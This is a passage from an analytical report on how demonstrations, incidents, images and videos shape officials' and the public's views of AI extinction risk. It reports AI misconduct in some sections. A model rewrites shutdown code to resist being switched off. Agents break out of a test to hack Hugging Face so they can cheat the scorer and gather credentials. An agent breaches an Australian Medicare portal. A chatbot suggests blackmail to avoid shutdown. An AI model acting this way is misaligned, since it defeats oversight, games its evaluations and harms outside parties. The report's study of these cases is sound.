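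Vivalt and Coville asked participants how well a program would work, showed them results with a randomly chosen size and margin of error, and asked again. Participants paid too little attention to the margin of error, and they changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified and to be too confident in that estimate.

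Papers about AI's dangers start at a disadvantage if officials discount bad news in general, but Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in Brazil and did not find it. Disappointing results for an aid program are also a different kind of bad news from a threat to everyone's life. Vivalt and Coville's lesson about precision is easier to apply. Their participants judged evidence better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a margin of error. A speaker who cites "20%" should add that it comes from eight questions, because an official can't know that from the percentage alone.

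### Graphs and brain images

Persuasion guides sometimes advise speakers to make their material look scientific. The advice rests partly on two well-known results that other researchers failed to reproduce.

*Seeing Is Believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) found that students rated the reasoning in short articles about the brain more highly when a brain image accompanied them. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. *Blinded with Science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that a trivial graph raised the share of readers who believed a made-up drug worked from 68% to 97%. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) describes four attempts to replicate this, with 623 participants. The graph made the text no more persuasive,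 and sometimes less, though it may have slightly helped people understand the numbers.

The evidence that scientific wording persuades people has held up better than the evidence that pictures do. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred explanations of psychological findings when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience, and that adding a brain image made no further difference. A speaker could exploit this by adding technical terms to a talk, but listeners would then accept the argument because of words that don't support it. A chart belongs in a briefing when it makes a number easier to grasp, as it might for the gap between 20% and 6%.

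## Demonstrations and real incidents

Campaigners like demonstrations because a lawmaker who won't read a paper may still watch a machine do something alarming. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to cite real incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computers nobody had asked them to touch. Audiences grasp demonstrations and incidents more easily than a percentage from an experiment. But people tend to remember what the system did and forget the conditions that led to it.

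### Four things a demonstration can show

A demonstration or real incident can show that an AI system is capable of something, that it misbehaved in a test, that it misbehaved in the real world, or that people can misuse it. Each of these leaves a different part of the argument that AI could cause extinction unproved.

| What it shows | Example | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model finds security flaws in software while an audience watches | The system has harmful goals, gains great power, defeats attempts to stop it, and kills everyone |
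| Misbehavior in a test | A robot's AI disables the off switch | The system does the same outside the test, gains great power, defeats attempts to stop it, and kills everyone |
| Misbehavior in the real world | Agents break into another company's servers | The system gains far more power, defeats attempts to stop it, and kills everyone |
| Misuse by people | A model without safeguards explains how to plan an attack | Somebody wants to kill everyone, gets the materials and skill, builds a weapon that works, and overcomes every defense |

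Real-world misbehavior by AI systems leaves the shortest chain of argument, with three steps remaining. Misuse belongs to a separate argument, because a terrorist with a chatbot is a human using a tool, which is not evidence that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Misuse also falls far short of extinction in scale, since an attack that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive.

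### Models without safeguards in the House

On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried "jailbroken" AI models, which lack the safeguards that make ordinary chatbots refuse dangerous requests. A Department of Homeland Security research center on terrorism ran the closed session with the House Homeland Security Committee, which reprinted Politico's report on the session as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026).

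The researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the model without them gave step-by-step instructions. Members could also type in their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

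Showing the two models side by side was good practice because it isolated the effect of the safeguards. A comparison with an ordinary web search would have revealed more about the danger, by showing how much the AI adds to what an attacker could already find. A wrong answer can also frighten someone who isn't an expert, and even with good instructions, nobody can build a nuclear bomb without nuclear material.

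According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, members said the session had given them new urgency about regulating AI. Representative August Pfluger said that "guardrails need to be attached", and Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". But the researchers had just shown that people can remove guardrails, and Ogles noted that most of the tools were available off the shelf. A law requiring companies to add safeguards would do little about altered models already in circulation.

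Both men were talking about terrorists and children's safety, so a campaigner who cites this session to show that Congress fears extinction would be misreporting it.

### Test tubes at the White House

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a White House briefing in 2023. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients from a recipe supplied by a chatbot, which could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly.

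A New York Times article, republished in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), seems to tell the same story differently. In its version, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, questioned ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and an unnamed colleague took them to the White House. When retelling the story, it is therefore safer not to say that Casagrande got the recipe himself.

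The tubes proved that a person could get instructions from a chatbot and buy the ingredients, but not that a beginner could turn those ingredients into a virus. Esvelt is an expert, so he knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong answer. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert, told the Times that viruses are as intricate as fine clocks, and asked whether an amateur could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch. Some research supports him, finding that chatbots can teach novices certain laboratory skills but give little help with the full range of work needed to make a virus from scratch.

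Some evidence also suggests that the danger is growing. In another study the Times cites, ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. Knowing the answers doesn't give someone the manual skill, but it removes one obstacle. Palacios himself was concerned about what AI could do for people who already have experience.

No public record seems to link the box to a particular decision. By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had a biosecurity team of about 30 people, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post report. The Trump administration then cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, though the administration has since begun to strengthen its defenses. Even if the tubes convinced the officials in the room, many of them soon left, and their replacements would need the same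 briefing.

### A robot dog and its off switch

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, demonstrated a language model resisting shutdown while controlling a robot dog. The model's task was to patrol a room with a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When it saw a person press the button, it sometimes took steps to stay on, such as changing the code that handled the shutdown. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

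With only ten trials, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the model may have resisted as often on the robot as in simulation. In simulation, the model resisted less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, but it still sometimes resisted. As in the earlier shutdown tests, it may have resisted only because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, which was to patrol.

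No one seems to have reported officials watching the robot, but a written description did reach Congress in the *AI Safety Briefing*, a leaflet Torres wrote for lawmakers. It says the AI rewrote some of its code so that a person couldn't press the off button. The leaflet doesn't mention that this happened 3 times in 10, so a reader could assume the robot did it every time. The description is also slightly wrong, because the person did press the button and the model stopped it from working.

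With a 30% chance of resistance in each run, a single live demonstration to a committee would usually fail to show the behavior. A presenter can avoid this by playing a recording of a successful run, but should tell the audience how many runs there were.

### When a demonstration sells the product

In May 2026, a few weeks after the session with jailbroken models, Anthropic executives gave the same House committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that members watched it find and reason through flaws in software. A committee aide told CyberScoop that the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of getting such models to federal agencies, so that the agencies could fix their flaws before an enemy found them.

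That is a sensible response to a powerful tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants fewer of them. A capability impresses people whether or not it frightens them, and officials who believe a rival country will soon have it may want it more.

Robotics companies use demonstrations to persuade lawmakers. Tang and O'Brien (2025) reported that Tesla, Boston Dynamics and other robotics firms had brought their products to Capitol Hill while asking for a national strategy to help the industry. MeriTalk covered a roundtable where a large security robot stood in the corner, ready to be demonstrated to lawmakers. A witness asked for 1% of each agency's maintenance, operations and support budgets to go to automation.

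### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a test when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody arranged the break-in, so it avoids the objection skeptics can raise to any demonstration, that somebody set it up.

In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to break into software and retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some may have had no known solution.

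Agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and then to get onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

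The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Most already had the right answers but had obtained them by cheating, and they thought the scorer would detect the cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for it, so attacking another company didn't improve the agents' scores.

The attack supports the second step of the argument for extinction risk, that developers can't set a system's goals precisely. It is also some evidence for the third, that capable systems will seek power. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is the kind of behavior instrumental convergence predicts.

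The fourth step is that people won't be able to take back control, but in this incident they did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, and OpenAI shut down the responsible model. But OpenAI was slow. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the company didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

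Early accounts of an incident can be wrong. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that all evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but its August report described agents that had drifted away from their tasks. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, also had limits. They sent three people to OpenAI for six days, without payment, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help read the transcripts, and Platformer quotes them as saying they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

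Informed people drew very different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She said on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that this was a personal view. Nobody can measure how close an event comes to takeover, and the second half of the way may be much harder than the first. Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

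An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, thought the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance", and pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company did use its first announcement to invite security teams to apply for access to its hacking models. But it also says it delayed its most advanced training runs, which is a lot to give up for publicity.

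### How Congress responded

| Date in 2026 | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Unveiled a bill to let the government order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models |
| August 3 | Representatives Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | Asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models got past safeguards and why it hadn't noticed sooner |
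| September | Senator Josh Hawley (Republican) | Told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and asked 16 questions |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) | Planned a closed briefing for lawmakers with Cotra among the speakers |

The first and most ambitious response was the AI Kill Switch Act, described in a Politico article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reprinted, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The government could act if a model hid its abilities, evaded a shutdown order or escaped control, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage. The bill therefore addressed loss of control as well as hacking.

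OpenAI had disclosed its role only two days earlier, so the attack is very unlikely to have inspired the whole bill. Moran had introduced another bill on incident reporting the month before. The attack probably drew attention to the proposal more than it prompted it.

The other responses sought information. Ogles, who had watched the jailbroken models in April, joined Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". It also relays a report that three senators were drafting a safety bill largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A plainly worded warning may have influenced those senators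 more than an attack that had been public for seven weeks.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

The strongest government response followed a much smaller incident. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

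Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of "billions" of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after the email.

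Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. In November his government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, mandatory safety rules and penalties for companies that don't report incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

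Albanese called the direct effects "minor" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but argued that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. Campaigners can learn from this that an incident doesn't need casualties to move a government. It helps if the victim is an institution every voter knows and the company responsible kept quiet for months.

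The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, treats the breach as a test of how ready the government is for AI-driven risks. The breach isn't evidence that Australia's leaders fear extinction, but some of the resulting powers, such as independent checks of models, could help against a system that is much harder to control. The government plans to legislate in 2027, so parliament could still weaken these powers.

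### What the published cases leave out

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case, a model escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

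The list includes only the incidents that OpenAI found and chose to reveal, so the true number is probably higher. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

Nineteen cases among billions of agent runs is a low rate, but rare failures still matter at that scale. A one-in-a-hundred-million failure will happen about ten times in every billion runs, and the severity of the worst case matters more than the average. The 19 cases also don't show how ordinary chatbots behave, because companies often test internal models with fewer safeguards than their products have.

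Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions during its own tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that some of this activity was aimed at real people. Campaigners can use this case to show that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, and it has the advantage that a government agency reported it.

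### Whether seeing is convincing

Many campaigners believe people will accept the danger once they see it for themselves. Officials' reactions are weak evidence for this. Pfluger called the April session "very scary", but he said this to reporters minutes after it ended, and nobody had asked him beforehand how worried he was. Politicians also have reasons to sound concerned about terrorism.

The requests officials made afterwards are more revealing, and they closely followed what the officials had been shown. Officials wanted guardrails after watching models without them, access after watching Mythos find flaws, and an off switch after agents had escaped. They could want all of these without believing that AI might cause extinction. Anyone who wants an audience to worry about extinction still has to explain how what the audience saw could lead to it.

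Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people alarmed about it either. The academic experts in Brauner and colleagues' study rated AI's risks lower than the public did, though they presumably see more of it than most people do. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to study it.

Real incidents may work better than staged ones. Engagious' focus groups responded better to the story of an escaped OpenAI model than to warnings from company heads, though that was not a clean comparison. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers often discuss extinction risk, describes the Hugging Face attack. The writer already knew the arguments, so the attack may have turned an abstract belief into a feeling. But the wider public's answers to the question Quinnipiac repeated, about harm in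 daily life, barely changed between March and September.

A proper test would randomly assign congressional staff to three groups. One would watch a model misbehave live, another would read a transcript of the same run, and a third would watch the model do something useful. A month later, researchers would ask all three about extinction risk, support for specific laws and interest in buying the product. They could then tell whether watching the misbehavior has more effect than reading about it, and whether fear or admiration lasts longer.

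## Photographs, films and online video

Few people will ever attend a live demonstration of an AI system, so most people who see AI misbehave will see it on a screen. Campaigners have spent heavily on online video since 2025, hoping to reach people who ignore written arguments. Research has found that video is good at convincing people that something happened, but only slightly better than a transcript at changing their opinions.

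### What an image can prove about the future

A camera records the past, so an image can support a claim about the future only if a separate argument connects the image to the claim.

| Image | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of damage | Something harmful happened there | What caused it, and whether anything worse will follow |
| Photograph of a data center | A company is building on a large scale | What the AI systems inside can do or will try to do |
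| Recording of an AI system at work | The system did this at least once | How often it does this, and why |
| Dramatized future | Nothing about what will happen | Whether any of it is likely |

Campaigners have hardly any photographs of damage done by AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left no physical damage to photograph. A speaker could show a photograph of a bombed city instead, which may help an audience grasp the scale of the disaster campaigners warn about, but the speaker should say that it is only a comparison.

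A photograph of a data center supports the first step of the argument for extinction risk, that companies are building ever more capable systems. But it would support an argument about electricity bills equally well, and many viewers may think of their bills first.

A recording has the same limits as a live demonstration, and an editor has also chosen where it starts and stops.

A dramatized future can help people who can't imagine how a computer program could kill anyone, because it can show how one step of the argument might lead to the next. It doesn't prove anything, though, and added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. "AI causes extinction" must be at least as likely as "AI causes extinction with an engineered virus in 2031", because the second is only one way the first could happen.

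People also tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it. *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future* (Newman, Azad and colleagues, 2016) describes an older experiment in which participants thought they were more likely to catch a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, than one with symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A film about an AI takeover could similarly make viewers think a takeover is more likely without giving them any new reason to think so.

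### Photographs that make claims feel true

A photograph can make a claim more believable even when it gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each one. Half the students judged "This famous person is alive", and the others judged "This famous person is dead". Half the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work.

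For little-known celebrities, the photograph made students more likely to answer "true" whichever claim they were judging, even though it couldn't have been evidence for both. A short verbal description of the photograph had a similar effect, so trust in cameras doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers suspect that any related information helps people think of things that seem to fit the claim. Photographs also made obscure trivia seem truer, such as the claim that macadamia nuts and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports a follow-up that retested people after 48 hours.

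Putting a picture of server racks next to the words "AI could end humanity" would be manipulative, and it may not make people more likely to believe the claim. In the 2016 experiments, people judged claims that a commodity such as manganese would be worth more or less in three months. A photograph of the commodity raised the share of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points for claims that it would be worth more, but only about 1 point for claims that it would be worth less. For claims about past prices, photographs increased "true" answers about equally for both kinds.

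The researchers think people expect good things of the future and use the photograph to confirm that expectation. If so, an irrelevant picture would do little to make people believe a prediction of extinction, and more to make them believe a promise that AI will cure diseases. Nobody seems to have tested either, and a quick guess about manganese is very different from a judgment about the end of humanity.

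### Believing a video and being persuaded by it

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether video persuades people better than writing, in two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. The first used 48 political advertisements and the second 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or receive nothing.

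The researchers measured whether participants believed that the events in the clip had happened, for instance that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. They separately measured whether participants agreed with the message, in this case that public college should be free. People often confuse the two. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, compares this to an advertisement for stain remover. A viewer can believe that the stain came out and still not want to buy the product.

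The table shows how much more effective the video was than the transcript, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 | Not asked |

In the first experiment, the average person who watched the video was more confident that the events happened than about 60% of those who read the transcript, but was more persuaded than only about 53% of them. Across all the clips, the video's smallest advantage over the transcript in belief was larger than its largest advantage in persuasion.

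Both formats persuaded people a little. People who read the transcript agreed more than those who received nothing, by 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. The political advertisements also made people rate their topics as more important, by 0.15 for video and 0.11 for text. That should interest campaigners whose main problem is getting people to see their issue as important, although a rating given just after watching may not last.

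Video therefore helps most when the audience doubts that an event happened. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a recording of the attack would add little for anyone who accepts the company's word. Video has only a small advantage in persuading people that the attack makes extinction more likely.

The experiments may underestimate video because participants had to pay attention to whatever they received, whereas people online can scroll past. As an invented example, suppose a post reaches 1,000 people, of whom 50 would read an article and 200 would watch a video. If each format persuades one in ten of the people who read or watch it, the article persuades five people and the video 20. Rand also thinks video may catch more people's attention. MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* describes Wittenberg's later work on whether video's real advantage lies in holding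 attention. On the other hand, a good article may persuade better than a dry transcript, which would make video's advantage smaller than the table suggests.

### How generated images weaken real ones

AI can now generate any of the four kinds of image. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell real photographs from generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Pavão chose difficult examples, so people may do better with the images they usually see online. But speakers can't count on an audience to recognize a real photograph as real.

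*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying images looked realistic and seemed like strong evidence.

Fakes then give people a reason to doubt genuine pictures. Poynter cites a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social, which was hard to believe because earlier posts had contained AI-manipulated images. Newman and Schwarz (2024), in *Misinformed by images*, warn that worry about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) may lower trust in all images, making them less able to mislead but also less able to inform. They add that a genuine photograph can also mislead if it comes from another event or shows a slanted view.

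In some tests, people have been better at telling real from fake with video than with still images. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 participants distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound and pictures than with only a transcript. Video generators have improved since, so this advantage may have shrunk.

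Video is also harder to deny. Brookings described experiments in which politicians falsely dismissed real scandals as misinformation. The lie cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points among people who had read about the scandal, but made no clear difference among those who had seen it on video. An AI company might therefore find it harder to deny an embarrassing incident that was recorded on video than one reported only in writing. The researchers suggest that such denials could become more effective against video as more people learn about deepfakes.

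*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone admitting guilt. The video influenced even viewers who had read and believed a warning that it was fake. A campaigner who makes a realistic scene of an AI disaster therefore can't assume that a label will stop viewers from treating it as evidence.

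A more general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to think this video was fake, but it still made them think the person was less guilty. Campaigners who warn the public about deepfakes could therefore weaken trust in their own recordings. They can protect genuine footage by publishing the unedited file and the system's logs, which at least gives doubtful viewers something to check.

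### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it, and that 62% of the households using a television at the time had it on.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) found that public attitudes hardly shifted after the broadcast of *The Day After*, which many people had expected to turn Americans against the arms race. They ran random national telephone surveys that evening, some before the film and some after it. Surveying people on one evening left little time for other news to affect the results. But the film had been in the news for weeks, so it may have affected opinion before the first call, and a survey that evening can't detect changes that come from talking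 about the film later.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a survey of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Besides policy, the survey included questions about how salient nuclear war was to people and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak argue that press reports of the opinion polls gave the wrong impression of the film's impact. The two studies may not contradict each other, since a film can make people think more about a danger without changing which policies they support.

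President Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film, along with other events that fall, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The film may have contributed, but the diary is weak evidence that it changed his mind about weapons. In the passage Mental Floss quotes, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" as well as to prevent a nuclear war. A supporter of a larger arsenal could have written the same. The Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner that September had also given Reagan reason to think about war.

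Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could flatten a city, because atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 and photographs of the ruins were familiar. The film only had to show the same thing happening to Americans on a larger scale. A film about AI extinction has no such precedent to draw on, so it must first convince viewers that the disaster is possible.

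This probably does make nuclear war easier to picture, but that didn't change the polls much. It may even have limited the film's effect, because people who already knew that nuclear war would be terrible had little to learn. Someone who has never heard how AI could kill everyone has more to learn from a good explanation. But many people already picture AI disaster as the killer robots they've seen in films, and a campaigner may have to replace that picture before explaining anything else.

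### *An Inconvenient Truth*

Al Gore's 2006 documentary about global warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, could show damage that had already begun, for example with before-and-after photographs of shrinking glaciers. Researchers also tracked its effects beyond a single evening.

The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed moviegoers before or after they saw *An Inconvenient Truth*. She also surveyed students before the film, after it and a month later. She reported in 2010 that the film increased knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce emissions, but that the students' willingness did not necessarily lead them to act over the following month.

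In 2011 the economist Grant Jacobsen published a study of whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a theater showing it, relative to areas farther away. The two groups of areas had similar buying patterns at other times, so the film was probably the cause. But Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

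Viewers could easily buy an offset the same night, but a campaign for a law needs support that lasts through months of hearings and votes. Campaigners who commission a film could release it shortly before a decision and give viewers something to do immediately, such as calling a representative.

### Paid creators and AI documentaries

For about a decade, wealthy donors who worried about AI mostly paid for work aimed at elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a shift towards the public, including training and paying people who already had an online audience. The Frame Fellowship, for example, was an eight-week program for about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. At least 60% of what they made during the program had to be about AI's effects on society. That could mean jobs as well as catastrophe, so the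 number of videos doesn't show how many people heard about extinction.

The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI paid established channels to cover the subject. Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science program *SciShow* received 1.8 million.

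Paying a presenter to reach an audience doesn't guarantee that the presenter agrees with the message. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously. His doubts may make him more believable to skeptical viewers. Payment also makes it easier for opponents to attack the message, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. Creators can at least avoid accusations of secrecy by telling viewers who paid.

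Exaggeration can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Anyone who remembers only the title may think an AI has killed somebody.

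Longer productions include *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat of superhuman AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how many people saw the film or what they thought of it.

### What views and viewer-minutes measure

Funders have tried to work out which videos are worth paying for. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch calculate viewer-minutes by multiplying a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people typically watch. They multiply the result by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message and how closely that message matches the funder's values, then divide by the video's cost.

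They estimate that good channels on AI safety deliver 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar spent on advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl would buy about 8 ordinary minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10.

The comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because the scores can greatly raise their totals. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles, an early maker of explainers about AI risk, had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million. Before any scores are applied, that is about 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as an advertisement delivers. They gave his audience a score of 12, which alone raises the figure to about 380.

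The underlying data were also unreliable. One creator replied that correcting the viewing time and cost for his short videos would raise his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. He added that the researchers had credited one podcast with its whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. Some podcasters also buy views through advertising. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, Mox, a venue that hosts work on AI safety, nevertheless cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 new creators.

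Even perfect viewing data would measure attention rather than persuasion. Three million viewer-minutes could come from 100,000 newcomers who each watched for half an hour, or from 5,000 fans who each watched for ten hours. The fans may have agreed before they started watching, and other viewers may watch to the end and come away less convinced.

The *SciShow* episode's 1.8 million views don't measure persuasion either. If each view was a different person, the episode persuaded 18,000 people if one in 100 changed their mind, but only 180 if one in 10,000 did. Funders could estimate the share persuaded by running a survey experiment and surveying viewers again after a month. They could then compare projects by the cost of changing one person's mind, which is closer to what they are trying to buy than views are.

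## Experiments on whole messages: argument, emotion and theme

Researchers have tested complete messages about AI extinction, including news reports, specially written articles, a public talk and one-line slogans. Most of those who measured beliefs found that people rated the danger a little higher afterwards. But extinction came last in the best-known ranking of messages, and some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about jobs and children instead. Both results can be true, because a message can change people's beliefs without being the one most likely to make them act.

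### News reports and videos

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read a news article or watched a video and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, though this ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

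The 40% figure is weak evidence of persuasion. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and has to name three threats to humanity will easily think of AI, even if the video's argument was poor. The rise in the average estimate is better evidence, because the average also reflects people who lowered their estimates. But Georgiadis had no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice.

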